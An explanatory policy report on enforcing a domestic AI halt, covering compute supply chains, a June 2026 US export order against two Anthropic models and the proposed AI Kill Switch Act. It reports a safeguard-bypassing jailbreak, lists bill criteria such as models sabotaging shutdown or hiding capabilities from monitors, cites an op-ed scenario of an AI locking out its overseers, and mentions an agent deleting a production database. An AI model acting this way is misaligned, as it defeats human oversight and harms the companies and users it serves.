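# Enforcing a domestic AI halt: ordering labs directly or cutting off their cloud computing, chips and electricity

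## What a halt would have to stop, and who supplies the labs

A domestic AI halt is a stop that a government imposes on AI companies in its own country. It applies mainly to frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic in the United States or Alibaba and DeepSeek in China. A government can order a lab to stop, or it can instead order the companies that supply the lab with computing, chips or electricity to cut it off.

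"Halt" can mean at least three things. A government may want a lab to stop serving a finished model to users, as happened when a US order took two Anthropic models offline in June 2026. It may want a lab to stop training a new model. Or it may want the country's stock of AI computing to stop growing, which would limit labs to the machines they already have. These aims need different orders, often to different companies, and achieving one may not achieve the others.

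### Training, inference and weights

A current AI model consists mostly of a very large set of numbers, called weights. During training, a lab runs vast amounts of data through the model and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the output. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) identifies this stage as the most compute-intensive part of developing a model. Further rounds of adjustment follow, which most labs call post-training. Inference is the use of the finished model. When a user types a question, chips holding a copy of the weights compute an answer. A lab can run many copies at once.

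Compute means chips and the time on them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), from a research group that tracks AI hardware, measures it in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a widely used data-center chip. It estimates that OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025 and Anthropic about 1.2 million, with wide error bars on both.

The same chips can usually both train models and serve them to customers, which complicates any halt aimed at only one of these uses. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports from the company's stock-market filing that Anthropic spent $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026 on serving customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for developing future models. If a government only stopped Anthropic from serving its models, the company would lose most of its income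 but could use the idle chips for training.

### What each kind of stop would take

Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, separate the ability to restrict training from the ability to restrict post-training and inference. If a lab has already trained a dangerous model, a ban on training comes too late, and the government has to restrict inference.

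An order to stop serving a lab's models would have to bind the cloud companies that host them as well as the lab, or require the lab to withdraw those companies' access. This looks like the easiest kind of halt to order, since the lab controls the connection between its users and its machines. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell access to Anthropic's models through their own cloud services, and Microsoft does the same with OpenAI's. Epoch AI notes that a lab may lack operational control over the machines involved.

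Published weights are a harder problem because anyone with a copy can run the model on other hardware. According to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), most Chinese labs publish their weights. By March 2026, Alibaba's Qwen models had more than 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, and no order to Alibaba could recall them.

A halt to training would leave finished models in service, so users would notice little at first and the lab would keep its revenue. Compliance would be hard to check because a training run and a large inference job look alike from outside the building. Both keep many chips busy and use a lot of electricity. The order would also have to specify whether it covers post-training, which a lab can use to improve an existing model without starting a new one.

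A stop to growth lets both activities continue but limits their future scale. Barnett and colleagues describe one version, a worldwide moratorium on making new AI chips. They think it might delay dangerous AI by decades, even if nobody governed the chips already in use, but only if it starts soon. They wrote in mid-2025 and cited a projection that AI computing would grow tenfold in two years, so much of the hardware they hoped to prevent may now exist.

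### Why compute is the usual point of control

The idea of governing AI through its hardware predates all of the current proposals. Sastry and colleagues, who made the case at length in 2024, credit a 2018 paper by T. Hwang as among the first to highlight it. Chips are physical objects, unlike data, algorithms and trained models, which are easy to copy and hard to take back. A large AI project needs thousands of chips, usually in one place and drawing a lot of power, so officials can find it. The owner of the chips can lock a user out, and anyone with access can measure how much computing power there is. A handful of companies dominate the key steps of chip production, so a government has fewer parties to deal with.

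They also acknowledged that better algorithms reduce the compute a given capability requires, that some dangerous specialized models need little compute, and that controls give people a reason to evade them. Compute controls work well on the largest labs but poorly on everyone else.

Barnett and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, listed what a halt would technically require. Every plan they examined needs substantial control over compute, whether by tracking chips, monitoring data centers or restricting manufacture. Most also need limits on the release of model weights. They rated the readiness of three tools "high", meaning that no technological hurdle remains: inspecting data centers, tracking chip shipments and imposing restrictions on a data center as a whole. They gave a "low" rating to chips that report their own location or enforce rules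 on their own use, and to software that monitors what the chips are doing.

Governments have blunt tools, such as shutting down a building, but mostly lack the finer ones needed to prove that the building is running only permitted inference. Barnett and colleagues were considering a global halt, however, and a domestic one requires less because a government can inspect sites on its own soil without any rival's consent.

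### From chip designer to lab

The supply chain begins with chip designers. Nvidia is the largest, and Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei also design AI chips. Most designers own no factory. TSMC of Taiwan manufactures Nvidia's chips, and SMIC of Shanghai supplies Huawei, according to *China's Open-Weight Takeover*, a report by the venture investor Wing VC. This matters for a domestic halt because Washington can give an order to Nvidia but has much less direct authority over a factory in Taiwan.

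Server makers then mount the chips in machines with memory and networking, and a data center owner installs them. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI computing, has put the gap between delivery and paid use at about three months, later cut to weeks. Epoch AI estimates that about 69% of the AI computing Google owned at the end of 2025 was running. The estimate is based on assumed delays, not a count, but if it is roughly right, a ban on chip deliveries at that point would still have let Google expand its running capacity by more than 40%.

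The last links in the supply chain are the cloud provider, which rents out time on the machines, and the lab that rents it. Electricity enters at the data center, from a utility or from on-site generators. OpenAI alone used about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, comparable to the output of two large nuclear reactors. One company may hold several links, but *Who Owns What Inside an AI Data Center (And How to Tell)* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) points out that the power, the building, the machines and the cables can each have a different owner.

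Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*, describes OpenAI's 20-year lease on a campus in Ohio. SB Energy, a unit of the Japanese investment group SoftBank, will own and operate the site and plans to build a $33 billion power plant for it. The first 800 megawatts should come online in 2028. Nvidia will supply the chips and, according to press reports, will cover SB Energy's losses if OpenAI leaves and nobody else rents the site. A government that wanted to keep the campus from opening could target OpenAI, SB Energy or Nvidia. It would not have the usual independent power company to target, because SB Energy is also building the plant.

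### Which labs own their data centers

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI once planned to own data centers jointly with Oracle and SoftBank under the name Stargate. It now prefers to lease, according to a Financial Times report relayed in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI has effectively abandoned first-party Stargate data centers*. *OpenAI Is Building Its Own Global AI Infrastructure* (Becher, 2025) lists Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google among OpenAI's partners.

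*Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that around September 30, 2026, Anthropic began signing leases for a program named Anthropic Direct, through which it intends to depend less on cloud companies that compete with it. Outside partners will still secure the land and power and manage the data centers.

Chinese labs disclose less. In a study of 1,604 job advertisements, Epoch AI found that Alibaba and ByteDance have long run their own data centers and that startups can rent from them. Moonshot was hiring someone to buy cloud computing, and MiniMax was recruiting for its own data centers. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) cites people familiar with the plan who say DeepSeek is building a site there for at least 160,000 Huawei chips. TechSpot, again following the Financial Times, reported in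 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were also training models abroad, in leased data centers in Singapore and Malaysia.

| Lab | Who owns the data centers | Outside suppliers of computing | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Cloud companies | Mainly Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave; also Amazon and Google | Epoch AI; Becher |
| Anthropic | Cloud companies | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX, CoreWeave | Forlini; Epoch AI |
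| Google DeepMind | Google, its parent | SpaceX, which rents chips to Google from October 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Meta, its parent | CoreWeave, Google, Nebius and reportedly Oracle, for a smaller share | Epoch AI |
| SpaceXAI | SpaceX, its parent | Probably Oracle, for a small share | Epoch AI |
| Alibaba | Alibaba | Operators in Singapore and Malaysia (2025) | Epoch AI; TechSpot |
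| ByteDance | ByteDance | Operators in Singapore and Malaysia (2025) | Epoch AI; TechSpot |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek, at the site under construction | Unclear | TechNode |
| Moonshot | Cloud companies, at least in part | Unclear; Alibaba and ByteDance rent to startups | Epoch AI |
| MiniMax | Plans to build its own | Unclear | Epoch AI |

For Google, Meta, SpaceX, Alibaba and ByteDance, ordering the lab and ordering its cloud provider are largely the same thing, because both belong to the same company. Cutting off Google DeepMind's cloud computing, for example, would mean ordering Google to stop supplying its own lab. If Google resisted, the only outside companies left to compel would be those that sell it chips and electricity. About three-quarters of the AI computing that Google owned at the end of 2025 ran on chips it had designed itself.

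For a lab that rents its computing, such as Anthropic, an order goes to one company, while a cut-off has to bind several suppliers at once, at least five in Anthropic's case. Anthropic has built software that distributes its work across clouds and types of chip, so the company could shift work away from any supplier that dropped it, as far as the others had room. A cut-off has the advantage of not depending on the lab's cooperation, since a supplier such as Amazon can disconnect a tenant without its consent.

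But the suppliers have their own interests at stake. Google and SpaceX train rival models, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft have invested in Anthropic and are also its customers. SpaceX has rented Anthropic all of its Colossus 1 data center in Tennessee and part of a second for $1.25 billion a month.

Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count, so a government could reach most of the hardware with very few orders. Shutting it all down would also cut off many users who aren't developing frontier AI, since Epoch AI judges that most AI computing probably goes to other uses. To spare them, an order would have to name the customers to cut off and let the data centers keep running for everyone else.

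National borders limit the supplier route as well. Beijing can order Alibaba to stop training in Malaysia, but it can't order a Malaysian data center landlord to cut Alibaba off. This gap may have narrowed, since Wing VC reports that on May 31, 2026 the US Commerce Department extended its chip licensing rules to any buyer with a Chinese parent company.

### Five questions and a legal starting point

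Whichever route a government takes, its chances of enforcing a halt depend on whom it can compel, under what law, how fast the measure takes effect, what keeps running afterwards, and how the government undoes it.

A ban on chip deliveries would work slowly, because chips already in the pipeline would still go into service. If labs were ordered to stop serving their models, people could still run models whose weights had been published. Lifting the order may not be enough to undo a halt. Kahn puts Anthropic's commitments for future cloud computing at $475 billion or more, much of it due regardless of how much the company uses, while many of its customers can leave with little or no notice. After six months offline, a lab might still owe its cloud providers but have lost the customers whose payments covered those bills.

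In the United States, the legal question starts with *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered the Commerce Secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to head off a strike. The Supreme Court struck the order down within two months. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the Court that a president's power to issue such an order has to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and the Court found it in neither. Justice Robert Jackson added a scale that lawyers still use, in which presidential power is strongest when Congress has authorized the act, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the president acts against its will. The rule applies to both routes, so an order to Amazon to drop Anthropic needs a legal basis just as an order to Anthropic does.

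The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a memorandum written while President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI was in force, ranks the Defense Production Act among the most promising existing statutes. The act lets the president direct and allocate industrial output for national defense. In theory, the government could use it to direct chips away from a lab, or to order a lab to put other work ahead of a dangerous model. The institute considers this reading of the law unprecedentedly aggressive. No president had used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War, and during the COVID-19 pandemic the government used the act to speed up the production of masks and ventilators, not to stop production. The act lapses unless Congress renews it, and the 2019 renewal ran only to September 2025.

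Export controls are another candidate. They can apply within the country because US law treats showing controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, but they generally do not cover already published software. The Institute for Law & AI's short answer was that existing law could not support a full licensing system for frontier AI.

Chinese agencies also use informal instruction, a direction that officials give to companies without publishing an order.

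## The US order that took two Anthropic models offline in June 2026

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from accessing two of its models. Anthropic complied that evening, within five hours, by switching both models off for everyone. The order, which relied on an existing law, is the clearest American test so far of ordering a lab directly.

### Three days on the market

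Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both run on the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5, the public version, had safeguards meant to block such work. Mythos 5 had fewer, and only a small group of vetted partners could use it, for defensive security.

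Anthropic's relations with the government were already poor. The Pentagon had labeled the company a supply chain risk earlier that year. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the administration had also threatened export controls a couple of weeks before the order, after learning that a foreign entity with alleged ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos.

On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Senior officials met at the White House the next morning and then tried to reach Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) describes three calls between Amodei and about half a dozen officials, including Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The officials wanted Anthropic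 to withdraw the model voluntarily. Amodei argued that the bypass was narrow and defended the safeguards.

Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time. Users lost access by about 10 pm.

### The 90-minute deadline

Several accounts say Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, and the most detailed chronology, in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), places that deadline before the Commerce Department's order. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government phoned at 1 pm and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat but no details. That deadline would have expired at 2:30 pm, almost three hours before the letter came. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, also put the deadline before the export controls. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) instead attaches the deadline to the order itself.

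So the 90-minute deadline was most likely part of a telephone demand with no formal order behind it, and Anthropic let it pass. The figure comes from people close to the company. Officials describe the day differently, and one told Politico that they had spent hours "begging" Anthropic to cooperate. The letter took effect immediately, with no grace period, and Anthropic needed a little over four and a half hours to carry it out.

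### How a rule about foreigners became a shutdown for everyone

Lutnick acted under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department restrict exports of civilian goods, software and technology that could also serve military purposes. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the detailed rules, called the Export Administration Regulations. A new rule for a whole industry usually requires public notice and a comment period.

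An "is informed" letter avoids that delay. BIS uses it to tell one company that it now needs a license for a particular export, and the requirement binds the company immediately. BIS doesn't publish these letters. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) says BIS has used them fairly regularly to keep chips and chipmaking equipment from particular Chinese buyers. No other department has to agree to a letter. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, confirmed to a House committee in July that the Anthropic letter had not gone through interagency review, S&P Global (2026) reported.

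Lutnick cited two provisions. The first allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Dawn, 2026). The second lets BIS require a license where it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

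The requirement he imposed covered far more than those countries. Anthropic needed a license to export either model to "any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to the text quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

The words "wherever located" also covered people inside the United States, through the rule on deemed exports. Under that rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. A foreign person is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident (green card holder), such as an engineer in San Francisco on a work visa.

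Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, and some of its own staff were foreign nationals. The company wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

The total shutdown was therefore a side effect of Anthropic not knowing its customers' nationalities. This may not happen again, because Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect data on citizenship and nationality, as HSF Kramer points out. If a lab can reliably sort its users by nationality, an identical letter would leave the model running for Americans.

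### Whether using a model is an export

Three days after the letter, Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, judged the government's legal authority "plausible" and the facts unclear. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thinks that authority depends on what exactly the government is controlling.

Export law applies most clearly to model weights, because they are the technology itself. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule put weights under export control in January 2025, and the Trump administration abandoned the rule that May. But a customer who uses Fable 5 over the internet never receives the weights, which stay on the servers. A control on weights alone would have affected foreign employees who handle them, but not ordinary users.

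To reach those users, Commerce had to treat access to a running model as an export, which conflicts with its past guidance. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the bureau said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The opinions were still on the bureau's website when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. In January, the House had also passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give BIS power over remote access. The bill would have been unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

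Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the word "release", on which the deemed export rule depends. BIS explained in 2016 that a release must reveal the underlying technology, and that potential access to it is not enough. Someone who types a prompt into Fable 5 gets an answer but sees none of the weights, architecture or source code.

The government could reply by pointing to distillation, in which a rival asks a model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has warned that foreign labs such as DeepSeek do this. If a rival can copy a model's abilities by collecting enough answers, access starts to look like a transfer. The essay responds with a comparison to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. Engineers can sometimes recover the source code from object code, with difficulty, but the regulations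 expressly exclude object code from the deemed export rule.

Rozenshtein suggested another theory, that the controlled technology is the model's individual answers. The regulations cover information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which include some tools for cyberattacks. Users do receive the answers, so this theory avoids the problem with "release". But it supports a ban only on dangerous answers, and Lutnick had restricted the models as a whole. To justify that, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't block the dangerous answers, which the two sides disputed.

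Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House also raised procedural objections in a June 18 letter to Lutnick, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act requires before officials identify an emerging technology. They also asked for the factual basis of the military intelligence finding and whether other companies' models had the same capability.

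The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the law behind most US sanctions, would probably have given the government no better legal basis. The *Harvard Law Review* essay notes that Congress barred its use against "informational materials", a category that arguably includes a model and its answers. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Herrera and Nolan that Lutnick's letter was on "very shaky legal ground".

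The critics appear to have the better argument on remote access, but it made no difference on June 12 because Anthropic complied first and objected afterwards. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer based in the US with staff in Canada, sued on June 23 to have the order vacated. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), one of its grounds was that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so a judge no longer had an urgent reason to rule.

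### Two accounts of the danger

David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, gave the government's account on X that weekend. He said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak serious enough to make Fable 5 usable as a cyber weapon. He also said that the administration asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, that Amodei refused, and that the government imposed the controls reluctantly. A White House official told Politico that the National Security Agency had looked at Amazon's findings. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reported a further motive, a suspicion that a group linked to China already had access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had never raised this with the company.

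Anthropic called the episode a misunderstanding. It said the government had offered only verbal evidence of a technique that amounted to asking the model to read code and fix the flaws in it. When the company later tested the technique on other models, several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including its small Haiku 4.5.

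The company ran these tests on its own product. But Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions.

The government's technical case is harder to assess because Lutnick's letter included no findings. Kessler told the House committee that the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model and "wasn't based on a phone call". When members pressed him on whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to another part of the department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to Anthropic, researchers from that center have since tested both the old and the new safeguards and agree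 that they are extraordinarily strong.

If Anthropic is right, the government took a widely used model off the market over something that competitors' models could also do. Lutnick didn't have to publish a standard, show evidence or hear from the company first, which made the letter fast but also made such a mistake possible. Rozenshtein wants Congress to write a framework with standards and a defined process. Anthropic also supports a power to block unsafe releases, provided a statute sets out a fair and transparent process.

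### Amazon and the cloud platforms

The warning that set off the order came from Amazon, one of Anthropic's cloud providers and resellers. Amazon has also invested at least $13 billion in the company since 2023.

Accounts differ on how this came about. People familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that Jassy brought up the jailbreak during a call with White House officials on an unrelated subject, and that the officials encouraged him to take it to Bessent. Politico's source claimed the administration had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Axios reported that at least five other companies called officials that Thursday and Friday. Amazon has said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it doesn't share the details.

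Lutnick's letter bound Anthropic, and no separate order to the cloud companies is known, so it appears that nobody ordered Amazon to cut Anthropic off. The models still disappeared from the cloud companies' platforms. When Anthropic announced Fable 5's return, it promised to restore access on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's services "as quickly as possible", after its own apps and developer platform. The wording suggests that Anthropic controlled whether its resellers could offer the model.

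To stop a model from being served, a government may not need to send orders to every company that hosts it if the lab can withdraw it from all of them. Lawyers still thought some access might continue. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised businesses to check whether any provider was still routing requests to the suspended models through managed services or secondary platforms. It also warned businesses that their own software might call the models automatically on behalf of foreign staff.

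### How the government lifted the order

Anthropic could formally apply for a license through a government website, but in practice it negotiated. Its technical staff were in Washington by Sunday, June 14, but by Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse. Both models were still offline on June 18, the date some accounts wrongly give for their return, and the four House members mentioned the "continued unavailability" in their letter.

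Lutnick first eased the order on June 26, when he let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organizations. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, counts more than 100 US companies and federal agencies on the list. Reddie (2026) reported in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos but Major Questions Remain* that the exemption also covered the foreign employees of those organizations and of Anthropic. On June 30, Lutnick removed the license requirement for both models, 18 days after imposing it. Fable 5 began to return to users on July 1.

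Anthropic made concessions to get the export controls lifted. It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and reported that it blocked the technique from Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that Lutnick based his decision on Anthropic's commitments to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use, and work with the government on release protocols for current and future models. He reserved the right to reimpose the license requirement if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

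The Commerce Department lifted the controls with one letter and could reimpose them with another. Meanwhile, the government has gained a say in models that Anthropic hasn't released yet.

The order also seems to have influenced other labs. According to HSF Kramer, the administration asked OpenAI in late June to stagger the launch of its GPT-5.6 models, and the company released them first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. There is no sign that Commerce had to send a letter. One person familiar with the Anthropic order described the result to Axios as a "de-facto licensing regime".

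### Could the same power stop training?

The June order stopped Anthropic from serving two models. It didn't require the company to stop training new ones.

A second letter of the same kind could not simply forbid training, because a license requirement applies only to exports. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the June letter covered sending a model out of the United States, moving it from one foreign country to another, transferring it within a foreign country (an "in-country transfer"), and releasing it to a foreign person inside the United States. A US citizen who trains a model in an Ohio data center does none of these things, and neither does a company that installs more chips there.

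Commerce could still make training harder by requiring a license before any foreign national works with the weights or source code of a model under development. This would be easier to defend legally than the June order, since an employee who handles the weights does receive the technology. A lab would then have to get licenses for its foreign researchers or take them off the project. Axios reported that many of Anthropic's foreign-born workers need access to its models, although the requirement would not affect those who have become citizens or permanent residents. Rozenshtein warned that such a control could shut out some of the people needed to fix a dangerous model.

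A lab that wanted to copy weights to a data center abroad would also need an export license. Neither measure would stop citizens and permanent residents from training models in the United States, so a government that wanted to halt training there would need a different law. Kessler's description of the power was roughly accurate when he told the House committee that BIS has tools "to limit the dissemination of the models".

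### If Anthropic had refused

Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for any breach. Under the Export Control Reform Act, a willful violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. The civil fine can reach twice the value of the transaction, and the department can bar a violator from exporting. A $1 million fine means little to a company that investors valued at $965 billion, but its executives would have had to weigh the risk of prison. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and a public dispute with the government could have hurt the offering.

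Penalties apply only after a violation, however, and BIS could not switch off the servers itself. If Anthropic had kept Fable 5 running, the government would have had to seek an injunction, bring a prosecution, or turn to the cloud companies that run the servers. In court, the government's weak position on remote access would have started to matter. The act shields most export control decisions from the usual grounds for challenging a federal agency, but a company can still argue that officials went beyond the statute or violated the Constitution.

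We can only guess how long a lawsuit would have taken. Judges can issue temporary orders within days, and the Supreme Court decided the steel seizure case in under two months. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began in February, and Judge Rita Lin granted the company a preliminary injunction in late March. But she did not rule that the Pentagon had acted illegally until late August, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026), and the government was expected to contest that ruling. The 18 days of negotiation were quick compared with the wait for either decision, and HSF Kramer advises other companies to consider negotiating too. But Anthropic expected to lose only two products for a short time, while the rest of its business continued. A lab ordered to stop training indefinitely would have much more to gain from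 a lawsuit.

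## The AI Kill Switch Act and other proposed powers to order a shutdown

On July 23, 2026, three weeks after Fable 5 came back online, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced H.R. 9917, the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order the largest AI companies to restrict or shut down a model that had gone wrong, so officials would no longer have to stretch export law to do it. It deals mainly with models in use and would do little to stop a lab from training new ones.

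### Which companies and models it covers

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) defines a "covered technology" as an AI system whose development took more than $100 million worth of computing power at US cloud prices. A "covered entity" is a company that operates such a system, or a product that incorporates one, and offers it to third parties through a hosted service or programming interface. The company and its affiliates must also have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. Companies that offer a model only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

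The revenue test could exempt new models in the year they are released. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, so the model earned nothing in 2025. If the $500 million has to come from that one model, the law would not have applied to Anthropic because of Fable 5 until 2027. The sponsors presumably meant a company's revenue from all its large models. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the Homeland Security Department that would run the scheme, could clarify this when it updates both definitions, which it would have to do within 90 days and then every year.

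Within the same 90 days, CISA would have to write rules requiring these companies to maintain the technical ability to shut their models down. Its voluntary standards on how to do so would not be due for another 90 days.

Lieu has said that the bill as written doesn't cover open-weight models, whose weights are published. He explained in a CNBC interview that a developer can't fix copies that other people already have (summarized in Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026).

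### What counts as an incident

The secretary could issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Any of these would qualify:

- The model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The model does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The model hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
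- The model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

The incident must also happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a model on purpose to find its flaws.

Only the clause on deaths and damage requires any harm, though The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* calls the bar high, "at least on paper". The definition of loss of control has no minimum severity and isn't limited to the examples it gives, such as a model changing its own safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights. Read literally, it could cover an incident that Lieu (2026) mentions in *AI is already too powerful*, in which an AI agent deleted a software company's production database in April.

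H.R. 9917 would probably cover misuse by people only once it had killed 10 people or caused $100 million in damage. The June order responded to a jailbreak, so the bill probably wouldn't have authorized it, even though the sponsors cite the June shutdown as a reason for their bill.

### From the order to the appeal

Before issuing an order, the secretary would have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, but neither could veto it. The action ordered must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident". The bill lists four possible actions: stopping inference, cutting off users, suspending particular accounts or patterns of use, and shutting the model down.

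| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| Within 15 days of learning of an incident | The company reports it to the department |
| Day 0 | The secretary issues the order |
| As soon as practicable | The company preserves the weights and usage data, notifies operators and users, and confirms that it has carried out the order |
| Within 48 hours of the order | The company may ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force |
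| Within five days of that petition | The secretary decides; no answer counts as a refusal |
| Within 60 days of the order | The company may ask the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit to review it |

CISA would check compliance through audits, inspections or data from the company's systems, and the secretary would report to Congress. The emergency power doesn't appear to depend on CISA finishing its rules, so the department could use it as soon as the bill became law.

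The company would know within a week whether the secretary had changed the decision. A court could take much longer, because the bill sets no deadline for a ruling. The bill also sets no expiry date for an order and no conditions for lifting one, so a shutdown would last until the secretary withdrew the order or a court suspended it or struck it down. The company could then put the model back into service, since it would have to keep the weights.

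### Fines come after a hearing

A company that broke the general rules, for instance by failing to maintain a shutdown capability, could face a civil fine of up to $2 million a day. The maximum for defying an emergency order would be $20 million a day. In both cases the department would first have to give the company reasonable notice and an opportunity for a hearing, so it could not fine a lab immediately. The eventual fine could still count every day of the violation.

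The largest labs could afford to pay the fines for a while. Going by the figures Kahn took from its stock-market filing, Anthropic spent about $67 million a day in the first half of 2026 on serving its models and on computing for new ones. The maximum fine is less than a third of that. The bill also forgives violations caused by a technical defect if the company fixes it within 30 days of discovering it, so a lab whose off switch failed in an emergency might owe nothing.

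A lawsuit would put more pressure on a lab that refused. The secretary could refer the matter to the Attorney General, who could ask a federal district court for "appropriate relief", even before a violation occurred. That would presumably include an injunction, and executives who ignored one could be held in contempt. The bill creates no criminal offense, whereas a willful breach of the June export order could have led to prison.

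### A deployed model that resists shutdown

The bill works best when a model that is serving customers interferes with its lab's instruction to stop. This is a covered incident even if nobody has been harmed, and the secretary could order the lab to stop inference at once.

A shutdown order works only if the lab can still carry it out. A critical Washington Examiner op-ed, *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), opens with an AI that has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked out the people in charge. Somebody would then have to disconnect the machines from outside. The data center's owner could probably do this, but the bill would give the department no power over the owner unless the owner was also a covered entity.

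### A model still in training

An unreleased model has no outside users and no revenue, and Lieu has said he does not want to interfere with such models. He told CNBC, "We don't slow down how they build their models."

The government could still try, because a lab that sells other large models is already a covered entity and the definition of covered technology doesn't mention release. The secretary's order "may include" the four listed actions, which suggests that others are possible. Stopping inference would also interrupt reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a program rewards a model's successful attempts at tasks, because the model has to run to make those attempts. It would not interrupt the earlier stage of training, in which the model learns from existing text.

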